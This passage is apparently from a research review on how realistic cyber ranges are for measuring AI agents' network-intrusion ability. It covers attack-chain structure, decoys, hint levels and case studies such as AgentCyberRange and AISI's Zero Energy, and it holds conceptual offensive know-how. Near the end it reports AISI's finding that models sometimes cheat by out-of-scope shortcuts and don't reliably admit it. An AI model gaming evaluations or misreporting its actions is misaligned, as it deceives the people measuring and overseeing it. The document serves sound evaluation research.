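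This argument has a gap, because two different attacks can both be realistic. Some real intruders take over three machines and some take over dozens. Participants did not mark down the smaller attacks, but they might still have marked down an absurd one. To find out, researchers would have to include a deliberately unrealistic scenario, such as an intruder who knows every password from the start, and see whether the score fell. Until somebody does this, it is safe to conclude only that believability ratings don't separate one plausible attack from another.

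All three statements on the believability scale concern the adversary's plan and the threat it posed. A participant could strongly agree with all three and still think that no company would set up its servers the way the exercise did.

Several features of the study weaken the claim that the two kinds of attack train people equally well. The four scales overlap heavily, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.90, and mostly measure a general impression of scenario quality, so the four equivalence results amount to little more than one. Differences between people accounted for 76 to 83 per cent of the variation in ratings, so each participant tended to give all three scenarios similar marks. This could be because the scenarios were equally good or because participants settled on a mark and repeated it. On eleven of the twelve statements, more than 15 per cent of responses were also at the maximum,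 which left less room for a better scenario to score higher.

These faults weaken the sceptical conclusion about technical likeness much less. If participants gave similar ratings out of habit, or because they had enjoyed the exercise, those ratings are an even poorer guide to how the attacks worked.

Because of non-response, the analysis covers only 58 per cent of those who had faced a generated scenario. Each participant compared scenarios with one another, so the missing people would change the result only if they had noticed a difference that the others had not. This could have happened if, for instance, the most experienced defenders were the least likely to respond.

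Participants reported their own learning. Tung and colleagues acknowledge that students in classrooms can misjudge how much they have learned, but argue that a debriefing with concrete feedback makes people better judges of it. Even if it does, participants' confidence doesn't show that they got better at defending a network, which seriously limits what organisers can conclude from the study about training value.

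The evidence comes from only four attack scenarios in one exercise, and the researchers chose the generated ones from a larger set that AEGIS produced. It therefore doesn't show that generated attacks are believable in general. But a few cases are enough to show that technically very different attacks can be equally believable.

### Defenders and attackers as judges

The raters at CIDeX were defenders, who see an attack through the traces it leaves. A team that noticed only part of the 28-host attack may have seen little more than a team facing the 4-host attack. Experiments on automated attack tools show that these traces can be a poor guide to what an attacker achieves. Holm and Helgeson ran four tools in 283 tests of six hours each, on a range with 56 machines and no active defences. One tool, Lore, compromised 97 per cent of the machines on average, and another, Infection Monkey, compromised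 none. Yet the tools set off similar numbers of serious intrusion alerts, apart from Caldera, which set off significantly more when it started with high privileges. A defender who watched only those alerts could hardly have told whether an attack had compromised nearly every machine or none. Analysts in an exercise also read logs and investigate, so they would do better, but it is unclear how much better.

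The nearest parallel to the CIDeX study also involves Lore. In *Evaluation of a Red Team Automation Tool in Live Cyber Defence Exercises*, Holm and Reuben (2024) had Lore and human red teams attack 72 security analysts in two exercises. They tested ten hypotheses about how the analysts perceived and handled the attacks, and found no significant difference between Lore and the human red teams on any. They usefully supplemented the analysts' opinions by checking their incident reports against a record of what had happened, and performance was similar whichever attacker the analysts faced. But Holm and Reuben took the absence of a significant difference as a sign that the analysts could not tell the attackers apart, which is a weaker basis than an equivalence test. Landauer and colleagues cite a later study, by Holm and Sommestad, that also suggests participants can't tell Lore from a human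 red team.

The judges in the CIDeX and Lore studies were all defenders, and their approval of a range deserves less weight than experienced attackers' approval would. An attacker might notice that a password is too easy to find, or that two parts of the network are connected in a way no real company would allow. A defender reading logs has little reason to notice either. Few studies seem to ask attackers for their judgment.

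Evaluators would learn more by letting expert attackers attack the range without a script and recording which routes they found, where they got stuck and for how long. They could then compare those records with what the same people encounter in their paid work. Giving the experts the same questionnaire would not help much, because their answers too might reflect a general impression.

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) applies this more direct approach to the attack tool Lore, which attacked a network that AI agents defended. In one setup, Lore ignored machines off the fastest route to a payroll server; in the other, it chose its targets more randomly and had more actions available. The researchers also ran Lore repeatedly without a defender to estimate how likely it was to compromise each machine. They used those estimates to judge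 how much a defending agent had changed the course of an attack, which they could not have learned from 72 analysts who found Lore convincing.

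## Obstacles and affordances that decide whether an intrusion succeeds

Relatively few features of a network determine whether an intruder reaches a target such as the payroll server. Some make a step of the attack possible, and others make a step harder. If a range is meant to show what an agent could do elsewhere, its builders have to reproduce these features accurately, but they don't need to be careful about the rest.

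### Telling obstacles and affordances from scenery

Each step of an attack has preconditions. Tung and colleagues formalize them for AEGIS, their attack-planning system. Every exploit in their model has four parts: the machines the intruder must already control, the network connections the exploit needs, the access it yields, and the probability that it works. An attack is a path on which the access gained at one step meets the preconditions of the next.

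An affordance is a feature of the network that supplies a precondition for one of the intruder's steps, such as a service the intruder can reach or a password that works on two machines. An obstacle is a feature that lowers the intruder's chance of completing a step, such as a firewall between two parts of the network (segmentation) or protective software on a host. Any feature that is neither an affordance nor an obstacle is scenery.

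A feature of the network is an obstacle if removing it would raise an intruder's chance of completing some step. It is an affordance if removing it would take away a way of completing a step, which would leave no chance of completing it if there were no other way. It is scenery if removing it would change nothing for any step.

Whether an obstacle stops an intrusion depends on the intruder and on its budget, such as the time allowed. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) reports that an AI attacker facing no defender needed about 48 hours to take over one exercise network and about 4 hours to take over another, and attributes the difference to segmentation. Because the attacker took over both, the two networks would score the same in a test without a time limit, but under an eight-hour limit the attack on the slower network would fail. Segmentation may not explain the whole difference, because *Dynamic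 Cyber Ranges*, which seems to use the same two networks, mentions that the slower one also had hardened machines.

Some features, such as an unstable remote session, are difficult to classify. The instability is an obstacle because the intruder has to break in again each time the session drops, but nobody put it there to keep intruders out. The CIDeX runs don't settle whether it is a realistic obstacle. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas et al., 2025) reports similar trouble on quite different networks. Its agents often sent commands through the original exploit, whereas real attackers mostly install a program that keeps a connection open. This suggests that the agents' technique was at least partly to blame.

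An account lockout rule hinders an intruder who guesses passwords, but it has no effect on one who has found the right password in a file. It also has no effect if the agent's instructions forbid guessing, so a test with those instructions doesn't measure how the agent would cope with lockouts.

A service that looks vulnerable but isn't is an obstacle when the agent has limited time, because trying to exploit it leaves less time for steps that could work. With unlimited time, it wouldn't affect whether the intrusion succeeds, because it neither blocks nor opens a route.

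A company logo on an intranet page doesn't affect whether an intrusion succeeds, but a software maker's logo on a login page may, because it identifies the product and therefore the known flaws to try. Anthropic reports that one of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, recognised a web application from a scan and recalled a serious flaw in it without prompting.

An internal document that names a server is an affordance if the intruder has no other way of learning that the server exists. If a two-minute scan would reveal the server anyway, the document gives the intruder little help. But if the document also contains a working password, it may be the most important file on the network.

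Affordances can also arise by accident. Researchers at RAND, a US research institute, saw one model save time and money by building on progress another model had left on the target. AEGIS found open ports, default passwords and lax firewall rules that the builders of the CIDeX network had not intended, and each was a possible shortcut.

### The arithmetic of an attack chain

If the steps of a chain succeed or fail independently, the chance of completing the whole chain is the product of the chances of the steps:

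P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Consider a chain of ten steps.

| Chain | Calculation | Chance of completing it |
|---|---|---|
| All ten steps at 0.9 | 0.9¹⁰ | 35% |
| One step lowered to 0.3 | 0.9⁹ × 0.3 | 12% |
| A second independent route past that step, also at 0.3 | 0.9⁹ × (1 − 0.7 × 0.7) | 20% |

If agents complete the hard step 30 per cent of the time on real networks, but 90 per cent of the time in a range that leaves out the obstacle that makes it hard, the range will overstate their overall success rate by a factor of three, even if the other nine steps are faithful. Adding realistic emails and staff photographs won't correct the error, because they don't change the success rate. Accidentally leaving a second route open is a smaller mistake, but it still raises the measured success rate by two-thirds.

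Small errors also matter if there are enough of them. If all ten steps are at 0.8 when they should be at 0.9, the chance of completing the chain falls from 35 to 11 per cent, about the same as with a single step at 0.3. A builder therefore can't focus on the hardest step and neglect the others, although a single easy step at 0.8 lowers the chance only to 31 per cent.

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* puts a related idea into a scoring system for the difficulty of attack scenarios. Designers score each step, usually between 0 and 10, and combine the scores as follows:

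scenario score = ln(e^s₁ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1)) + planning score / 5

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores of the steps, and the planning score reflects how hard it is to coordinate the whole operation. Without the planning score, one step at 7 and nine at 2 combine to 7.05, so the nine easy steps add almost nothing. Ten steps at 5 combine to 7.3. In Irregular's worked example, which imitates a Russian espionage group, the hardest of ten steps scores 3.4 and all ten combine to about 4.6, so the easier steps do contribute. The scores are experts' judgements of how difficult the steps are for people, and evaluators can't convert them into an agent's chances of success.

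Multiplying the probabilities is only correct if the steps are independent, and they often aren't, because a single early event can affect everything that follows. Suppose an agent attempts a chain of ten steps. In half its runs it sets up a stable connection and then completes every step. In the other half it doesn't, and it completes each step only 80 per cent of the time. Each step, taken alone, still has a success rate of 90 per cent, so multiplying would give a 35 per cent chance of completing the chain. The agent actually completes it in 55 per cent of runs, because its failures are concentrated in the runs without a stable connection.

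Alternative routes can also depend on each other. If both routes past the hard step require the same skill, an agent that lacks it will fail on both, and the second route adds nothing to the 12 per cent. The same is true of repeated attempts. If each try at a step has a 0.3 chance of success, at least one of three independent tries will succeed 66 per cent of the time, but an agent that doesn't know how to do the step may fail a hundred times in a row. All the tries also draw on the same budget. Evaluators should therefore measure the success of whole chains directly and use the multiplication to judge which errors in a range would affect the results most.

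### Two agents on the CIDeX network

The trial by Tung and colleagues on part of the CIDeX 2025 network shows how an attack can stall at a single stage. To test whether existing agents could work out attacks for a defence exercise, they ran Cochise, an open-source tool for attacking company networks, and OpenHands, a general-purpose programming agent, three times each. Both agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and started from a machine that could reach only the internet-facing part of the network.

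| Stage | Cochise | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Finding hosts and services | Succeeded in every run | Succeeded in every run |
| First access | Failed in every run | Succeeded in every run |
| Working from the foothold | Never attempted | Failed in every run |
| Lateral movement | Never attempted | Never attempted |

Cochise couldn't move laterally because it never had a foothold. In all three runs it focused on one web server's flaws, which could at best leak information, instead of looking for machines where it could run commands. It also never tried an exploit that might have worked, because the version numbers didn't match.

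OpenHands, the agent that kept losing its connection, broke in every time with published exploits. It scanned only one internal subnet (a block of neighbouring addresses), which limited how many machines it could find to attack next.

The network did contain a workable attack path. AEGIS, using the openly available model Kimi K2, later found one and carried it out, gaining control of the server that manages the network's accounts. It tested each exploit separately before combining them, and a built-in routine made it stabilise weak connections. However, AEGIS had access to every machine from the start, so its success doesn't show that an agent working from outside should have found the path.

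Tung and colleagues judged from their own experience what a skilled human would have done, and they report no human attempt under the same conditions. Their diagnosis of the agents' mistakes is plausible, but they have little evidence for it, especially since the infrastructure faults cut every run short.

The trial's rules further limit what its results show. Tung and colleagues told both agents not to guess passwords, listen passively to network traffic or touch SSH, the standard service for logging in to another machine remotely. Cochise's original instructions had allowed password guessing. Intruders often move between machines by reusing credentials they have found, and AEGIS's own routine for this tries them over SSH. A rule in a prompt can close a route as effectively as a firewall. The trial therefore tested the agents on what was in effect a more restricted network than the one the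 exercise used, and comparisons with other results should account for the rules.

The trial is also out of date as a measure of what agents can do. Models have since completed both of AISI's original ranges. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* reports that by April 2026 an agent could take over every undefended professional exercise network it faced, including networks with more than 20 hosts in several segments. The companies behind that study sell AI security tools and cyber ranges, so they benefit from the finding that ordinary ranges have become too easy, but the finding is consistent with AISI's results. The trial is still a useful example of how to find the stage where an agent stops and ask what stopped it.

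### The level at which agents act

Agents with a command line have to write every command themselves. Singer and colleagues built Incalmo so that the model instead chooses among five tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and conventional programs carry them out. Two other services keep track of what the attacker has learned and suggest possible routes.

The researchers tested Incalmo on MHBench, a set of 40 networks they built with 22 to 50 hosts each, and allowed five trials of up to 75 minutes per network. Using Claude Sonnet 4, Incalmo captured at least one important machine or data file on 37 of the 40 networks, while the best command-line agent using the same model did so on 3. Incalmo captured at least one target in all five trials on 28 networks, and it captured every target on 9 networks.

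Singer and colleagues read the command-line agents' logs to find out what had gone wrong. Depending on the model and network, 47 to 90 per cent of the agents' tasks were irrelevant to a workable attack, and the agents carried out 6 to 41 per cent of tasks incorrectly. To find out what made Incalmo better, they replaced its five broad tasks with 19 narrow ones, such as reading a file. None of ten models then succeeded on any of ten networks. The narrow tasks were ready-made, so mistyped commands alone can't explain the failures. The models probably had trouble choosing the right actions and putting them in order.

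On the same networks, adding the broad tasks raised success from almost none to almost complete. The chance of completing a step therefore depends on both the network and the agent's tools. A range that offers a ready-made "move to the next machine" action removes much of the difficulty of that step, even if the firewalls and passwords are perfectly realistic. The narrow choice of actions on some training ranges is therefore a serious problem for testing.

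Even with Incalmo's help, the models failed on three networks. On these, the attacker had to scan from outside and then again from inside, because machines such as a vulnerable database server were visible only from within. The models didn't seem to account for a scan giving different results from different places. The obstacle was network segmentation, so a builder who put all the machines on one open network would have missed it.

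Newer models need less help. Anthropic compared two of its models on an MHBench network. Without Incalmo's tools, the older one, Claude Sonnet 3.5, searched its own machine, decided the environment was too restricted and gave up before finding the target. With the tools, it took data from all 48 databases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded without them in 2 of 5 trials, though it made no meaningful progress without them on 5 of the 9 ranges Anthropic tried. The same web server flaw was an affordance for the older model only when it had the right tools.

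Anthropic, which employs one of Incalmo's creators, notes that some of Incalmo's tools were made with the research scenarios in mind and that an attacker would need to add new ones for real networks. The 37 successes are therefore partly due to how well the toolkit fits the range.

### Taking obstacles and affordances from real incidents

Range builders can learn from past intrusions which obstacles and affordances real networks contain. The network in Anthropic's comparison is modeled on the 2017 theft of data from Equifax, a US credit-reporting company. The attackers broke into two web servers through a flaw that had been public for two months. They found unprotected credentials on one of them and used these to enter the databases. Singer and colleagues reproduced the conditions that made this possible: two vulnerable web servers that an outsider can reach, credentials stored on one of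 them, and databases that accept those credentials. Breaking into the other web server gives an attacker no further access.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a private set of tests that some AI developers use, turns this into a general method. Irregular analyses real incidents to identify the attackers' decisions and constraints and the conditions on the network. It arranges these in an attack tree, a branching diagram of the ways to reach a goal. For each step, the tree lists the skills an attacker needs and the conditions the network must meet. Irregular then builds a new network that meets those conditions but has a different layout.

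A range based on a real incident should copy the preconditions of each step, because they determine how hard the attack is. It can invent the names, addresses and arrangement of machines, so that a model that has read about the incident can't simply repeat it.

But investigators of an incident reconstruct the route that worked and can say much less about routes the attackers never tried or the victim's defences closed. The range's builder has to fill these in by judgement, and one extra route past a hard step can change the result considerably. Leaving out all the alternatives doesn't solve this problem, although *AgentCyberRange* notes that fixed attack paths are common in tests of what follows a break-in.

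Irregular acknowledges that its simulated environments can't fully reproduce the complexity of working systems. It has good reason to keep the scenarios private, since this keeps them out of training data, but it also means outsiders can't check how faithfully a scenario follows the incident it is based on.

### Realism where an attacker's costs lie

No builder can reproduce every obstacle with equal care. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) offer a way to choose among them. They drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks to select typical attack chains. In each chain they looked for bottlenecks, the stages attackers find hardest, and considered the time, labour and specialist knowledge required, as well as the difficulty of repeating the attack on many targets. They then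 designed tests of whether AI makes those stages less demanding.

They use the framework to choose what to test, but it applies equally well to realism within a range. If attackers normally spend days working out which of hundreds of accounts has access to the payroll system, a range with three accounts removes most of that work, even if it copies the payroll software's menus exactly.

The time an expert needs can vary greatly from step to step. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports a run from early 2026 in which a model completed 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones (69 per cent). AISI estimated at the time that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole chain (43 per cent). It later raised its estimate for the chain to 20 hours. Under the original estimate, the last ten steps accounted for more than half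 of the time, so errors in how the range models them would matter disproportionately.

The main weakness of the framework is that it measures difficulty for people. When Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model now long out of date, it solved 40 per cent of the challenges on avoiding detection and about 6 per cent of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. They attribute the better result partly to the detection challenges needing fewer exact commands in a row, which has little to do with what human attackers find hard. Difficulty for people is a good place to start, but evaluators should also look at where agents get stuck and check that the range is realistic there.

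Testing a bottleneck in isolation also involves a trade-off. Rodriguez and colleagues confined each vulnerability challenge to one service or machine so that the model couldn't avoid the flaw by, for example, stealing a password. This gives a clean estimate for one step by one method, but it can't show how often an intruder would need that method, because stealing a password might be easier on a whole network.

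### A check against a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a rare comparison on a working network. With a university's cooperation, ten professionals and several AI agents looked for weaknesses in computer science networks with about 8,000 hosts. Each participant had an account with a student's permissions. Scores combined each weakness's technical difficulty and severity. One of the agents was ARTEMIS, the researchers' own scaffold, in which a supervising model directs other agents in parallel. The researchers counted ten hours of its work. The better of its two versions came second overall, and nine of its eleven submissions were valid.

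The live university network separated two agents that had performed about equally on capture-the-flag problems. On Cybench, a set of such problems, GPT-5 solved 48.6 per cent with the ARTEMIS scaffold and 45.9 per cent with a simpler one called CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the university network, GPT-5 scored 53.2 points with ARTEMIS and 19.4 with CyAgent. Keeping track of a large network over many hours is evidently a skill that the Cybench problems hardly required.

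Incalmo, running GPT-5, found no weaknesses. It stalled during early scanning, which Lin and colleagues blame on its rigid sequence of tasks. Incalmo had 37 successes on MHBench, but the two results aren't quite comparable. It was built to capture particular targets, whereas here it had to find weaknesses of any kind, on a network at least 160 times the size of any in MHBench. Even so, the difference shows that a score from one family of ranges can be a very poor predictor of performance elsewhere.

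The university network also contained obstacles that a range builder might not think to include. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take over a Windows machine through a remote-control page in a web browser. ARTEMIS, which works with text commands, reported minor faults in the page instead. It also reported failed logins as successful because the server answered them with a normal-looking response that led back to the login page.

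An old server, by contrast, was a much greater obstacle to the professionals than to the agents. Modern browsers would not open its page because its encryption was outdated, and the professionals gave up, but both versions of ARTEMIS got through from the command line. A range with only current software would not have included such a server.

The study has limits as an outside check. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked, so the live network lacked one of its usual obstacles. Participants looked for separate weaknesses and did not have to complete a chain leading to an objective. The sample was too small for reliable statistical comparisons, and the agents used models from 2025. A closer check would be to test the same agents, with the same objective, on a live network and on a range copied from it. Lin and colleagues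 plan to build runnable replicas of such networks, which would make that comparison possible.

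## Hints, dead ends and the setting of difficulty

Participants in the study by Lin and colleagues had to work out for themselves which of about 8,000 machines on a university network were worth attacking. Organisers of training exercises usually spare people most of that search by leaving out irrelevant machines, steering everyone towards the lesson and helping teams that get stuck. This is good teaching, but it makes a range easier in ways that a list of its firewalls and passwords wouldn't show.

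### Why exercises narrow the choices

The most obvious reason to limit dead ends in a training exercise is time. Cyber Czech lasted one day, and a learner who spends half of it examining a print server that plays no part in the attack learns very little. Each exercise also teaches particular skills. If the lesson is how to investigate a compromised web server, the instructor wants every learner to reach that server, and a dozen other machines would draw some of them away. When a team gets stuck anyway, exercise control gives it a hint so that it can practise the later steps.

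Some platforms have this help built in. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* describes one that attaches a hint to each stage, which a real company's network would not have. For example, the pun "I am nuts and bolts about you" points to robots.txt, a file that lists the pages of a website that search engines should ignore.

Instructors also adjust difficulty to suit the learner. People learn little from a task they can already do, or from one so far beyond them that they can't tell what went wrong. They learn most when they fail at something specific, see why and try again. Learners who are bored or lost also stop trying, which is why Sommestad and colleagues list the right level of challenge as one of the things that motivate trainees. No single setting suits a mixed group, so organisers ask about skills beforehand and give hints on the day. As a result, each team does a slightly different exercise. This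 doesn't matter if the aim is for everyone to improve, but it makes the teams' scores hard to compare.

Evaluators want difficulty to match skill too, but for a statistical reason. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, combines results from many tasks with a method inspired by item response theory, which puts the difficulty of tasks and the ability of test-takers on one scale. In its simplest form:

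chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Evaluators learn very little about an agent's ability from tasks it almost always or almost never solves. A single attempt gives p(1 − p) units of information about ability, where p is the chance of success. This is 0.25 when the agent has an even chance and 0.0475 when it succeeds 95 per cent of the time, so an evaluator needs about five attempts at the easier task to learn as much as from one attempt at the harder task.

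Instructors can match a task's difficulty to a trainee's skill by making the task easier for anyone who is struggling. Evaluators have to prepare tasks of many difficulties instead and give every agent the same ones, because an agent that receives a hint has in effect taken a different test.

### Ghanem's criticism of training ranges

In the February 2025 talk on AISI's ranges, Ghanem said that ranges built for training often have "artificially narrow action spaces". Such a range demonstrates or tests one vulnerability, and players have little doubt about what they could be doing. An attack on a corporate network is much more open-ended. The intruder has to explore without getting caught, and may chain several weaknesses together and find that they lead nowhere.

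Ghanem also regrets the lack of red herrings and of any real need for reconnaissance, the work of finding out what is on a network and how it fits together. Much of this work is "incredibly boring", so no designer of a hacking competition would want to impose it on players. But Ghanem thinks it is well worth measuring because it probably contains the bottlenecks where the difference between people and models matters most.

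Leaving out the tedium could bias a test in either direction. An agent that loses track of what it has seen on a large network will look better on a small, tidy one, while an agent whose main advantage is reading configuration files without fatigue will look worse, at least compared with people.

Ghanem wants a range to have a coherent story for the intruder to piece together from clues, such as a document in one part of the network that reveals the layout of another. Adding more machines would therefore only partly answer the criticism. Such a story is hard to produce with tools that assemble ranges automatically from a stock of parts, because somebody has to design the clues and the network together.

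The criticism rests on what one institute found when it looked for suitable ranges. Ghanem gave no figures, named no ranges, and made the remarks about boredom while discussing hacking competitions. Researchers can test the underlying claim, that searching is a large part of the difficulty for an AI agent, by giving agents the results of the search and seeing how much better they do.

### The design of AgentCyberRange

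*AgentCyberRange*, which researchers at Fudan University published in June 2026, does this. In one half of the benchmark, agents look for 110 known vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. In the other, they start outside one of eight company-like networks and take over as many machines as they can.

The eight networks contain 156 hosts, of which 43 belong to an attack chain. The other 113 are decoys, machines that lie on no route to the objective. Each network has 15 to 23 hosts, with 3 to 6 on the chain. The hosts are spread over several segments, and an intruder can cross between segments only through a few machines connected to both.

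Every task comes in three versions, which differ in how much the prompt gives away:

| | Web applications | Company networks |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | Address of the application | Addresses of the entry points |
| Level 1 | Also the pages that contain vulnerabilities | Also a map of the network |
| Level 2 | Also the type of each vulnerability | Also specific weaknesses, such as known software flaws or where credentials have leaked |

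The researchers tested six systems, each a model with a coding program to run it, and gave them the same prompts and tools. Agents made three attempts at each task. They had 150 steps for a web application and 500 for a network, and two hours for either.

Software checked the results, so an agent could not just claim success. It had to prove that it could read a database it shouldn't have access to by returning a random string stored there, and that it controlled a machine by leaving a file in a set place. On some machines, that place was a folder that only an administrator can write to.

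This design meets several of Ghanem's objections. The networks are segmented, most machines are irrelevant, and some chains depend on information found along the way. It doesn't meet all of them, because the ranges consist of Linux containers and leave out phishing, cloud services and attacks on the Windows account systems that most large companies use.

### What an instructor's help would add

The table gives the average success rate over three attempts, in per cent.

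| System | Web, level 0 | Web, level 1 | Web, level 2 | Networks, level 0 | Networks, level 1 | Networks, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 32 | 33 | 32 | 33 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 | 21 | 24 | 15 | 11 | 30 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12 | 22 | 20 | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 15 | 21 | 12 | 11 | 16 |
| GLM 5.1 | 8 | 15 | 15 | 11 | 11 | 15 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 3 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 7 | 13 |

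Full hints raised the score of the best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from 16.1 to 33.0 per cent on web applications and from 31.7 to 46.3 per cent inside networks. If an instructor had given that help during an exercise without recording it, the web score would have been about twice what the agent achieved alone.

Help on this scale can outweigh the difference between models. Inside networks, Claude Opus 4.7 with full hints did about as well as GPT-5.5 with none. On web applications, both Claude and Qwen did better with level 1 hints than GPT-5.5 did without hints. But when every system gets the same hints, the ranking hardly changes. The order inside networks is identical at levels 0 and 2, and on web applications the only change is that DeepSeek passes Qwen by less than a point. Scores obtained with uniform hints can therefore still be used to rank systems, but not to estimate how an agent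 would perform unaided.

The levels also help to show where agents get stuck. On web applications, nearly all of GPT-5.5's gain came from learning which pages were vulnerable. Learning the type of vulnerability as well added less than a point, so much of the difficulty was evidently in finding the right page. GPT-5.5's detection rate fell from 35 per cent for vulnerabilities two interactions from the starting page to 11 per cent for those six away, an average fall of about a quarter with each additional interaction. The deeper vulnerabilities may have been harder in other ways too, but the level 1 results suggest that distance accounted for much of the fall.

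Inside networks, a map barely helped GPT-5.5. It improved at level 2, when the prompt named the weaknesses. In the logs, *AgentCyberRange* found agents spending many steps on hosts with no exploitable weakness, whereas an experienced human tester would have worked out which machines were promising. A map shows that a machine exists but not whether it is worth attacking. Level 2 hints reveal both which machines are worth attacking and how to attack them, so the scores can't separate the effects of the two kinds of help. An extra level that told agents only which hosts were decoys would separate them.

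One failure closely resembles Ghanem's example of the revealing document. Agents broke into a company wiki that held credentials for the company's source code server, and the code would have led them to the last machine. None of the six systems searched the wiki thoroughly enough to find the credentials, nor did PentestGPT-V2, an agent built for this kind of work. Competitions leave out tedious tasks like reading through someone else's wiki.

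Hint levels only approximate an instructor's help. The agents received all their hints at the start, whereas exercise control waits until a team is stuck and then gives the hint it needs. A well-timed hint could help more than the whole level 2 list. But even with the weaknesses named, GPT-5.5 took over fewer than half of the scored machines on an average attempt, so finding the weaknesses is not the only difficulty.

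Level 0 includes some help too. The prompt for the network tasks tells agents at every level not to divide their effort equally among "hardened/decoy entries", recommends tools for reaching machines deeper in the network and advises them to keep moving. A skilled intruder would know all this, but the prompt also confirms that there is a way in and that some machines are there to waste time, which no intruder can be sure of.

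### Newer models and an unmarked network

The scores describe models from the first half of 2026, and newer ones need far less guidance. In September, Irregular reported on FrontierCyber, a set of tasks against current commercial software and hardware with no planted vulnerability and no planned route. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy tasks and 30 per cent of the medium ones. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14 and 15 per cent, and these similar scores suggest that the difficulty labels didn't reflect what made a task hard for it.

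Zero Energy, the AISI range that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved in November, is the clearest case of a test without hints. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate Windows domains for corporate, management and research systems. The agents' goal was to gain administrative control of the research domain. They had a machine with network access, but no login for any domain and no further information on how to proceed. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen agents do in its earlier ranges.

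Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, after an unrelated fault cut a twelfth short. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had spent five months building the range, and that the models solved it the first time the institute used it.

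The two-hour limit in AgentCyberRange looks very tight beside these results. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and its median run took 15.4 hours. Under a two-hour limit, it would have scored zero out of 12 on a network it can break into every time. A limit that suits this year's models may be badly wrong for later ones.

### When a decoy is clutter and when it is a puzzle

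Most machines on a real network are of no use to a particular intruder, so a range without decoys is unrealistic. But a designer can use decoys to make a range arbitrarily hard, and then the score partly measures how well the agent recognizes that designer's decoys.

One way to tell realistic dead ends from artificial ones is to ask whether the machine would be there if nobody were being tested. A print server, an old staff directory or a half-finished test website would be, and an agent that wastes a day on them would probably do the same in a real company. A server named "payroll-backup" that holds a password for a nonexistent account was put there to fool the participant, so an agent that falls for it shows little about how it would fare elsewhere. The exception is a network whose owner sets traps for intruders, since those traps are part of its defences.

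Clutter also has to take a realistic amount of effort to rule out. An AgentCyberRange network has about 14 decoys on average. An agent that spends 5 steps on each uses 70 of its 500 steps, while one that spends 20 on each uses 280, more than half. The same decoys can therefore be a minor nuisance or the main reason an agent fails, depending on how long they stay plausible.

Decoys built with little effort tend to make a range too easy, because an empty machine is easy to recognize as unimportant. In one run, GPT-5.5 quickly dismissed a memcached service (a temporary store that speeds up websites) because it was empty. In a working company the store would normally contain data, and an intruder would have to look through it. Filling every decoy with believable content takes a lot of work, so builders are tempted to leave them empty.

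Removing the clutter can make a range harder as well as easier. Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no real users or accumulated old systems. Thesis9 points out that this gives an attacker less to search but also fewer ways in. A forgotten server that wastes one attacker's time may be another's best way in, as it was for the agents on the university network that got into an outdated server the professionals had given up on.

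### Routes that nobody planned

Participants sometimes reach the objective by a route the designers never intended. In a class, learners might log in with a default password the designers forgot to change and skip the technique the lesson is about. The instructor can change the password before the next group arrives. Evaluators can close such a route too, but then earlier and later scores come from different tests, and the evaluators still have to decide what to do with the runs that used it.

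In the web application half of *AgentCyberRange*, an agent gets credit only if its attack works and uses a page on the reference list. GPT-5.5 found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images with AI, but the flaw didn't count toward the score because it wasn't on the list. The researchers reported it separately. In the network half, any route counts as long as the agent reaches each machine through that machine's exposed services or through another machine it has taken over.

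A fixed list keeps scores comparable and spares the researchers from checking every unexpected claim by hand. But it gives an agent no credit for succeeding by an unexpected method. The rule for the networks is better for measuring what an agent could do to a real company, because an intrusion harms the company whether or not the intruder used the expected flaw.

An unplanned route should count if a real intruder could take an equivalent one on a comparable network. Logging in with a default password that someone forgot to change clearly counts, but breaking into the computer that hosts the range or into the scoring software does not, because a company's network has neither.

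Zero Energy is a harder case. Its designers planted no route, so every solution was unplanned. They also misconfigured a router, which let agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, as Zorz reports from AISI's technical report. Real companies misconfigure routers too, so it would be reasonable to count the successes in full. But the range was supposed to show how agents fare against a carefully secured network, and its outer boundary was not carefully secured.

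AISI kept the results but narrowed the claim. It treats the runs as if the attacker already had a foothold, and the next version of the range will test an outside start and an inside start separately. This is sensible, because the agents still had to get from that foothold to control of the research domain without any credentials, and the successes are good evidence that they can.

Evaluators can only apply such a rule if they know which route the agent took. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going out of scope or breaking an explicit rule to reach the goal by a shortcut the task shouldn't permit. Every model AISI checked sometimes attempted it. Asking the models afterwards didn't work well, because they didn't reliably admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand before it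 publishes scores, and used a second language model to look for cheating at scale. That model can miss cases, so its counts are lower bounds.

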